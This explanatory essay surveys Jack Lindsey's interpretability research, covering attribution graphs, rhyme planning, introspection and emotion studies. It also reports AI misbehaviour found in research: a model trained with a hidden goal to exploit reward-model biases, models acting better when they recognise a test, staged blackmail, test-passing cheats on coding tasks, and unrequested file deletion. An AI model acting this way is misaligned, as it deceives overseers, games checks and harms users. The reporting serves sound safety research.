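# Jack Lindsey on interpretability as the biology and neuroscience of AI

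## Language models as organisms, and attribution graphs as a microscope

Jack Lindsey leads the "model psych" team within the interpretability group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, according to MATS's profile *Jack Lindsey*, and joined Anthropic in about 2024. He was lead author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), written with Wes Gurnee and 25 other colleagues.

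Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally to produce its behaviour. Lindsey thinks researchers in this field should work like biologists and neuroscientists studying an unfamiliar animal. They would observe a language model with good instruments, intervene in it, and build up understanding from particular cases.

### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, an algorithm runs the network on vast amounts of writing and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of its connections to make the right token slightly more likely. Further training usually turns the model into an assistant such as Claude. In a podcast interview, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey responded to people who dismiss these systems as "just predicting the next token"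 by saying that a musician is likewise just playing the next note, which is true but leaves out the practice and thinking ahead that go into the note.

The network consists of small computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network and outputs a number called its activation. Claude uses a design called the transformer, which has two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, and layers of neurons (MLP layers, for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information at each position. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record all of this. Lindsey, who had built computational models of recordings from animal brains, said this access was a big reason he changed fields. He added that researchers still do not really understand what goes on inside the model.

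Part of the difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If that is right, the neuron is the wrong unit to study. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns inside the model that respond to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas".

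The hypothesis is now in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to unrelated inputs but makes the same contribution to the output, raising the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.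 Other researchers still assume superposition, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Lindsey's 2025 work also assumed it, and the method below includes a step designed solely to get around it.

### The organism argument

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* opens by comparing language models with living things. The argument is roughly as follows, premise by premise.

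1. A simple process can produce intricate mechanisms. The principles of evolution are straightforward and the bodies it has produced are not. Training algorithms are simple too, and what they produce appears to be complicated.
2. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model. People wrote the training algorithm, and the algorithm did the rest.
3. There is therefore no blueprint to consult, and researchers have to discover the mechanisms by observation and experiment, as biologists do.

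The mechanisms inside a language model resemble biology because they are very intricate and nobody designed them. The lack of a designer would not be enough by itself. Nobody designed the orbits of the planets either, yet a few equations describe them very well, and an astronomer can use those equations to predict a great deal without looking.

The premise about design is easier to support. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two then combine. No engineer wrote either path. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the textbook method of carrying the one, so researchers can't rely on the model's own account to learn how it works.

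Intricacy is harder to establish, because how complicated a mechanism looks depends on the tools and units used to describe it. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts, but Cammarata complains that poor tools made networks look like tangles. A network with neurons that are easy to interpret could still be intricate, but it would be less daunting than the 2025 work suggests.

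The organism argument supports doing natural science on models, but it doesn't by itself show that researchers need to look inside them. Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath restated the argument in their section of a joint report by researchers from several organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues). They wrote that understanding the mechanisms of AI models is closer to natural science than to engineering or computer science, because those mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. They also pointed out that classical genetics and the theory of evolution came from observing things on the surface, and that researchers discovered many important facts about language models from behaviour alone. The case for looking inside rests on their further claim that some questions are difficult to settle by watching behaviour, such as whether a model really plans ahead or only gives a convincing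 imitation of planning.

The most obvious strain on the comparison with organisms is that people choose what training is for, whereas no one sets a target for evolution. Developers decide that a model should predict text, and later that it should be helpful or refuse certain requests. A closer parallel might be animal breeding, where the breeder picks the trait but not the physiology that produces it. One case study in the biology paper fits this parallel rather well. The researchers examined a model that its trainers had deliberately taught to exhibit particular biases, one of which was to put chocolate in recipes even where it did not belong. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The trainers had chosen that outcome but not how the model reached it, and the researchers found two routes. One ran through features that represented the biases in general. The other,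 which was stronger, led to chocolate from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs. The researchers knew from the goal of training what to look for, but not which routes they would find.

Models also do not live or reproduce, which limits what one can borrow from evolutionary theory. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, breed and pass on their traits, whereas training adjusts the connections of a single network. Some people have tried to treat the circuits inside a network (groups of connected parts that do a job together) as the things that compete and survive. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tried to develop this idea in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* but was dissatisfied with it, because its predictions depend on how one defines a circuit and its environment. Lindsey and colleagues use evolution only as an example of a simple process with intricate results,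 so their argument does not require anything in a network to reproduce.

The comparison is weakest at the level of parts. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of a body, but they warn against taking this too literally because features, unlike cells, are not well defined. This matters because a cell has a membrane, so the number of cells in a leaf does not depend on who counts them, whereas the number of features depends on the tool used to extract them. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes extracting anywhere from 300,000 to 30 million features from the same Claude model, depending on the size of the tool they trained.

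The organism argument would still hold even if features turned out to be the wrong unit. Biologists work at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath expect interpretability to need a similar mix. Anthropic's team has since moved in that direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that over the past year the team had shifted from the long-term programme of breaking models down completely into interpretable components to work with nearer-term uses in safety, and to describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

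### How the microscope works

The 2025 papers use the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. The authors liken it to a microscope, a metaphor their co-author Chris Olah had used years before. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

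The work begins with a replacement model, a more readable copy in which features stand in for neurons. The researchers keep the attention layers of the original and train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the layers of neurons put out. Each feature in it reads from one layer and can write to that layer and to all the later ones. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

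Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

Here y is the output of a layer of neurons in the original model, ŷ is what the features produce in its place, and the sum runs over all layers. The penalty grows as more features become active and as they act more strongly, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the copy could be accurate but as unreadable as the original. The penalty keeps the number of active features at each token position to about a hundred, out of the 30 million in the version that Lindsey and colleagues used. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text that activate it and writes down what they have in common.

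The copy is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a small research model with 18 layers, and their largest version predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors in one layer can also compound in the next.

For this reason the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt they study. They add error terms, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret an error term, and the graph shows nothing leading into it, but its size gives an idea of how much the explanation leaves out. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. As a result, the graph can show that information moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the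 sentence, but not why.

In return, the arithmetic becomes simple. With attention and a few other quantities fixed, the influence of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a plain product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5. The arrow between them has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The values of all the arrows into "say Austin" add up exactly to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes its threshold. The researchers calculate these influences for the whole prompt, from the tokens at the bottom of the graph to the candidate outputs at the top.

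The resulting graph is too large to read, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. People then read the labels, group features with related meanings and similar roles, and draw a simplified diagram of how the groups affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications are subjective. They report that a practised reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and has the overall picture within an hour or two.

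Most of this effort would still be useful if Cammarata turned out to be right about superposition. Ameisen and colleagues note that one can replace features with the model's own neurons, keep the later steps the same, and still learn something useful.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes it with "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Either process would produce "Austin", so the answer alone cannot show which one the model used.

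In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the model more likely to name a capital city. "Texas" and "say a capital" then together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through another group labelled "say Austin" and partly by acting on the output directly.

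The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that does not pass through "Texas". Systems biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop, in which one element affects another both directly and through an intermediate, with both routes pushing the same way. Such loops are common in living systems, but the name describes only the shape of the wiring, and it would take separate evidence to show that the loop does the same job in a model as in a cell. According to the graph, the model reasons in two steps and relies on an association at the same time, so it was a mistake to frame the original question as a choice between the two.

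All of this describes the replacement model. With its error terms added, that model gives exactly the same output as Claude on this prompt, but this isn't evidence that the two work alike, because the researchers added whatever was needed to make the outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation fits at that point but may be inaccurate elsewhere. A feature in the replacement model can write to every later layer at once, so it might do in one step what Claude does in several. That could produce a direct arrow like the one from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, and testing it requires changing something in Claude itself and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

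Lindsey and colleagues first did this by inhibiting groups of features in the original model. They had fixed the labels and groupings before measuring any effects. When they inhibited "Dallas", the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited "capital", "say a capital" fell and "Texas" hardly changed. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The graph's two branches, one for the place and one for the kind of answer, are therefore largely separate in Claude too.

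In a more striking test, the researchers gave the model the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The resulting graph matched the original, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this answer. The natural explanation is that the later part of the computation takes a state as its input and produces that state's capital. Other swaps also changed the answer, though some in which the substitute was not a U.S. state needed a stronger intervention.

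These interventions also have limits. To inhibit a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. The effect of such a drastic change is good evidence that the feature can drive the answer, but weaker evidence of how much it normally contributes. The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment, because the researchers hold the changed values in place up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the model's final output, which this artefact doesn't affect. By that standard "Sacramento" is a strong result, but it only tests the "Texas" step. It doesn't test the shortcut, because "Dallas" was presumably still pushing towards "Austin" throughout and the "California" features outweighed it.

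Other groups have since rebuilt the tools and found the same pattern elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a similar sentence about Dallas activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and the shortcut also appears. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen, who describe this work in the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, call attribution graphs "execution traces". Each graph follows a single run on a single prompt. It can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general. To study that, they suggest comparing the graphs of many related prompts to find what they share.

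## Why case studies come before general theory

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so the 2025 biology paper is a collection of case studies, each examining in detail how one model produces one behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues call these "existence proofs". A case study can show that a mechanism operates in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a certain prompt, but not how common it is there or whether other models have it. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples, but say they cannot guarantee it.

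Their argument for starting with such modest results has four premises.

1. Interpretability has no agreed basic concepts. The authors call it "pre-paradigmatic", a field still looking for the right abstractions.
2. In biology, descriptive work was essential to many conceptual breakthroughs.
3. Training produces mechanisms that researchers do not anticipate, so finding the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it.
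4. The value of a microscope lies in the discoveries it makes possible, so detailed cases are the best test of an interpretability tool.

They conclude that researchers should begin with bottom-up methods, looking for structure in a model without first forming a hypothesis about what is there.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Someone who already suspects that a model represents a concept can check with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the concept from the activations. But the total time is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the time it takes to test each one. If the right hypothesis is the fortieth and each test takes two days, the search takes 80 days. Attribution graphs take a lot of work to set up, but each further look then takes little. The authors accept that some details, such as the layer where a computation happens, are easy to find by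 trying every possibility. They also expect hypothesis-first methods to become stronger with AI help in guessing. If AI systems could propose and test hundreds of explanations with little effort, finding the right one might no longer be the hard part.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write the second line by improvising, going word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could plan, picking a possible ending first and writing towards it. The researchers expected Claude to improvise.

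The graph suggested that Claude was planning ahead. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features for comparisons.

Interventions on Claude itself supported this reading. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model reworded the line so that it could end in "habit". When they suppressed both words and activated "green", a feature from another poem, the final word was affected only if they did so at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line didn't rhyme, but it was sensible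 and led to the new word.

The random sample shows that this is more than a single lucky example. It is less clear how often Claude plans. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tool missed some or because Claude does not always plan.

### A model with a hidden goal

The model that recommended chocolate for soup came from an earlier project by Sam Marks and colleagues. They had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The training text included fictional documents about a study of these biases. Further training taught the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning the subject. It began to act on the other biases too, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it had been trained on.

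Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about the study or the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as dialogues between a human and an assistant. To their surprise, the feature was active in all 100, whatever the topic. When they removed the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases.

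One bias the model had picked up without direct training was to end a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. Inhibiting the bias-related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. In another test, the model listed top law schools and then abruptly urged the user to call 911 (42% of 50 samples) or to vote (56%). Inhibiting the features cut these figures to 6% and 0%.

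The effects are large, and comparing the two layouts is a good control. But the researchers already knew the goal, and documents in the training data stated it explicitly, which makes a matching feature much easier to find. The researchers leave open whether their method could find subtler goals that no document describes.

### What selected cases can support

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from the prompts that gave them satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. This selection hardly matters when a case is only meant to show that something exists. A biologist who finds one fish that breathes air has shown that such fish exist, however many ordinary fish the report leaves out.

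It matters much more for the premise about microscopes. We can judge a tool by its discoveries only if we know how often it fails and have an independent way to tell a discovery from an artefact. The people who built the tool also judged what counted as "satisfying insight".

The failures matter for safety as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. (These numbers are invented, and the quarter-of-prompts figure is not a detection rate.) If researchers look and find nothing, the probability of danger becomes:

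(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

The authors also conclude, without the arithmetic, that finding no problem using their current methods would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

The evidence that models develop unexpected mechanisms is also partly subjective. The authors say their cases revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not write down their hypotheses in advance or make a blinded comparison. The poem is their best example, because they report a specific expectation that turned out to be wrong. They also say that the details of a mechanism can be hard to guess even when its broad outline is unsurprising. They tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases, which makes it less likely that they picked cases because the interventions had worked.

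### Rhymes in other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that the evidence from poems consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot reproduce. They looked for planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (roughly, connection strengths), using a much simpler form of steering. To move a model from an "-ick" rhyme to an "-ain" rhyme, they added the following to its activations at one token:

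1.5 × (average activation for "-ain" lines − average activation for "-ick" lines)

This changed the rhyme in every model when they applied it to the last word of the first line. When they applied it to the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's plan, the effect was pronounced only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Steering the last word might only change which word the model tries to rhyme with, and that alone is not planning. So Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the second line had been written to lead to that rhyme.

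In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also co-wrote the biology paper. Steering made the larger models end on the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, but the words before it led up to it no better than those in the original lines did. These models often identify a rhyme early without writing towards it, except occasionally in short phrases such as "in the night". This may be compatible with the results of Maar and colleagues, who found that rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B mainly influenced words near the end of the line, so some of what they measured could be planning over a few words.

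Larger models do not always plan at the newline either. In all three model families they tested, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme more easily from the newline's internal state in larger models. To see whether the models used this information, they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

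Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the newline. In one of them, injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme at the end of that line. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the earlier finding of planning applies, not a refutation, partly because no attribution graphs were available for these models. The results can also depend heavily on which feature is injected. In one setup, swapping the feature for another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline, although the target word's probability stayed below 1%.

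The poem case has therefore held up as an existence proof, and researchers have found a similar use of the newline in two other models. But it is not a general account of how language models rhyme. The follow-up work also supports the bottom-up argument, because researchers learned from the original case where to look, and most of them could then use simpler tools.

### Nanda's proxy tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers easily fool themselves and need objective feedback. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, another tool for extracting features. The team measured how accurately the features reproduced a model's activations and how few were active at once. These scores improved, but the team learned little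 about whether the autoencoders were useful until it tried them on practical tasks.

Nanda therefore wants projects to have a "proxy task", an objective test where success would be real evidence of progress towards a goal that matters for safety. He also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first. One of his favourite examples is the work by Lindsey's team on steering a model away from recognising tests. By this standard, the hidden-goal study looks more valuable than the poem study, since Nanda lists uncovering a model's hidden goal as a suitable proxy task.

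Nanda's experience also supports part of the case for bottom-up methods. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Lindsey and colleagues propose using these methods in much the same way. Nanda also accepts curiosity-driven exploration, provided that researchers limit the time they spend on it (Nanda's team aims for two weeks) and then test their findings on a task. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described the aim as "model biology".

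One reader of Nanda's essay replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world, so demanding a route to impact might have discouraged them. Another response, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly endorses the new approach but cites Goodhart's law, warning that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Both points are reasons not to make every early investigation pass a test. But once someone claims that a tool is useful, a proxy task is a better check than successful cases chosen by its makers.

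### A physics of learning

A more theoretical alternative is to look for general laws of how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already emerging, and call it "learning mechanics". Their best reason for optimism is that nothing about training is hidden. In its basic form, each step follows a known rule:

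θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the full set of connection strengths, L is the error on the training task, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers can record every quantity at every step, which nobody can do for the evolution of a species. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. Physicists often deal with this by describing averages instead of individual particles, and Simon and colleagues point to similar successes in deep learning. For example, simple laws relating performance to scale already help developers decide how to allocate computing power.

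The rhyme studies show why such a theory would be useful. They have produced no rule for predicting which models will plan at the newline, and studying more cases might not produce one. But a law about average performance would not reveal whether a particular model has a hidden goal. Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to describe everything. They see interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics, and expect each to help the other.

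Physics also relied on description before theory. Simon and colleagues compare today's simple laws of deep learning to Kepler's laws, which summarised the motions of the planets decades before Newton explained them. They therefore disagree with the biological approach mostly about whether to describe particular mechanisms or averages first, and a field can do both.

Lindsey does not seem to reject theory, having come from theoretical neuroscience, which Lindsey jokingly calls "the fake neuroscience" because nobody in it touches a brain. The biology paper presents description as a way to find better concepts. It also calls top-down methods "complementary", but these are methods that test a hypothesis chosen in advance, and they need not involve mathematical theory.

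Lindsey also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors. According to one of its section headings, current methods for breaking networks into parts "lack solid theoretical foundations". The review carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of every author, so this is only weak evidence of what Lindsey thinks. But he and his colleagues are similarly frank about their own tools in the biology paper, where they write that cross-layer transcoders, which supply the features in their graphs, are probably not the best long-term way to understand models.

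## What Lindsey takes from neuroscience

Before joining Anthropic, Lindsey analysed recordings of brain activity in animals performing or learning tasks. In the 2026 podcast interview, he described the job as working out how a network of biological neurons enabled the animal to succeed. He was most interested in learning, and in how small changes in the connections between neurons add up to a new skill.

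The basic method of neuroscience carries over to language models. A researcher records activity while the subject does a task, looks for patterns that go with parts of the task, and then silences or stimulates those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes. But a neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to get the animal to cooperate. Researchers studying a language model face none of these limits and can repeat any task as often as they like.

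Lindsey admits that researchers still do not fully understand language models, despite having full access to them. Asked how studying animal brains qualified him to understand these models, he answered, "I'm not sure it does".

Lindsey places his team on the border between cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains produce thought, and psychology. The team studies the most human-seeming things models do: showing personality traits and emotional reactions, reporting on their own states, and recognising when a situation is a test.

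Much of this work depends on Lindsey's picture of the model as an author and Claude as a character it writes. Underneath, a chat is a script with lines for a human and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines. If the script named Joan of Arc instead, the model would write her lines as well as it could. The model can also write Claude out of character. In one staged test, older models read e-mails revealing that an employee was about to replace them and was having an affair, and some responded with blackmail. Lindsey compares this to Chekhov's gun, because the e-mails set up a story in which blackmail is the obvious next scene.

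### Noticing an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which he wrote alone, Lindsey asked whether Claude can report on its own internal states. Conversation cannot settle this, because models have read countless human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. So Lindsey planted a state he already knew about and asked the model whether it noticed anything. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", he calculated:

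activations on "Tell me about bread" − average activations on the same request with other words

Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added a multiple of a concept's activation pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. If it had already mentioned the concept, it might have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept talking about bread.

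In trials using 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. That rate is for the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it is close to the maximum for this setup. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the injections merely made the model more inclined to say yes, and found that they did not raise the rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was no. But when he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

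Another experiment tested whether the model uses such information without being told to introspect. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If he also injected the "bread" pattern before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check what it said against a record of what it was about to say. The injection worked best at a different layer than in the first experiment, which suggests several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

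Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, the models reported an injection in 54% and 32% of coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is.

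They found no false alarms, but ran only 30 trials without an injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Their other controls were less reassuring. In 29% of trials at one of the better settings, the injected Qwen model also reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to agree explains only part of the effect.

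Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit responsible. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features that make the model answer "no" by default, and earlier features that respond to an injection by suppressing those "no" features. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the trained assistant, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of denying inner states.

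The most serious challenge comes from *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is odd" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials with no injection but an odd prompt, such as one telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, they could not reliably tell odd prompts from injections.

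Lindsey himself had suggested an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism. He had also acknowledged not showing directly that the model represents its own state as a state, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense. Outsiders cannot run the test Singh and colleagues used on the Claude models Lindsey studied, and those models might do better. For now, the experiments support the modest claim that some models can register a disturbance in their own processing and sometimes report it.

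### Switching off the suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report, was the company's first to include tests that examine a model's internals. Researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in training. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger. They were also active when the model read e-mails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

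The researchers then used steering to suppress these features. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. On tests where it had shown no misaligned behaviour, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This is the experiment Nanda admires. It has practical value because it showed that the original score of zero was misleading.

The reason for the change in behaviour is less certain. A model with weaker features for "suspicious content" might believe the scenario is real, or it might be less wary of dubious actions in general. The model remarked on testing less often, which favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

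### Desperation and a mental workspace

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded the model's activations on stories about characters feeling particular emotions and extracted a pattern for each emotion. When the model repeatedly failed at a programming task, the "desperation" pattern grew stronger, and the model sometimes cheated by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening the pattern raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Sometimes the model's writing showed no sign of desperation.

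Lindsey also described a less intuitive result from early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Patterns for positive emotions grew stronger before the model took destructive actions nobody had asked for, such as deleting files. Steering against those emotions made the model more likely to stop and reconsider.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues borrowed global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, most brain processing is unconscious, while a small amount of information becomes available for many uses at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that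 token later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

About 25 such concepts are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. They seem to matter most for multi-step reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, but it answers 6 if researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Removing the most active patterns badly damaged multi-step reasoning but left simple classification intact. When the researchers removed 28 patterns related to recognising tests, the model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs of a staged scenario, compared with none before, which fits the earlier result from Sonnet 4.5.

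The tool is still rough. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of the text positions it averages over contribute mostly noise, and they describe a version that filters these out. More fundamentally, well-practised behaviour may bypass the workspace, so a harmful habit might never show up there.

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired much of the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey and that the study changed partly in response. Their review is a useful check on the comparison with brains, although they were judging an application of their own theory.

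### Starting from human concepts

The biology paper recommended looking for structure before forming a hypothesis. The emotion study departs furthest from this because it started with human emotions and searched for matching patterns. This approach could show what "desperation" does in Claude, but it could not have discovered an important state that has no human name.

The introspection experiments also start from familiar concepts, but they depend on them less. Lindsey reversed the patterns for concepts, which left them with no obvious meaning, and the model noticed them about as well as the originals. Random patterns had to be much stronger, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came closest to the bottom-up ideal, because the researchers compared stages of training to see which features had changed. Researchers using the Jacobian lens don't have to choose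 concepts in advance, but it covers only those that a single token can express.

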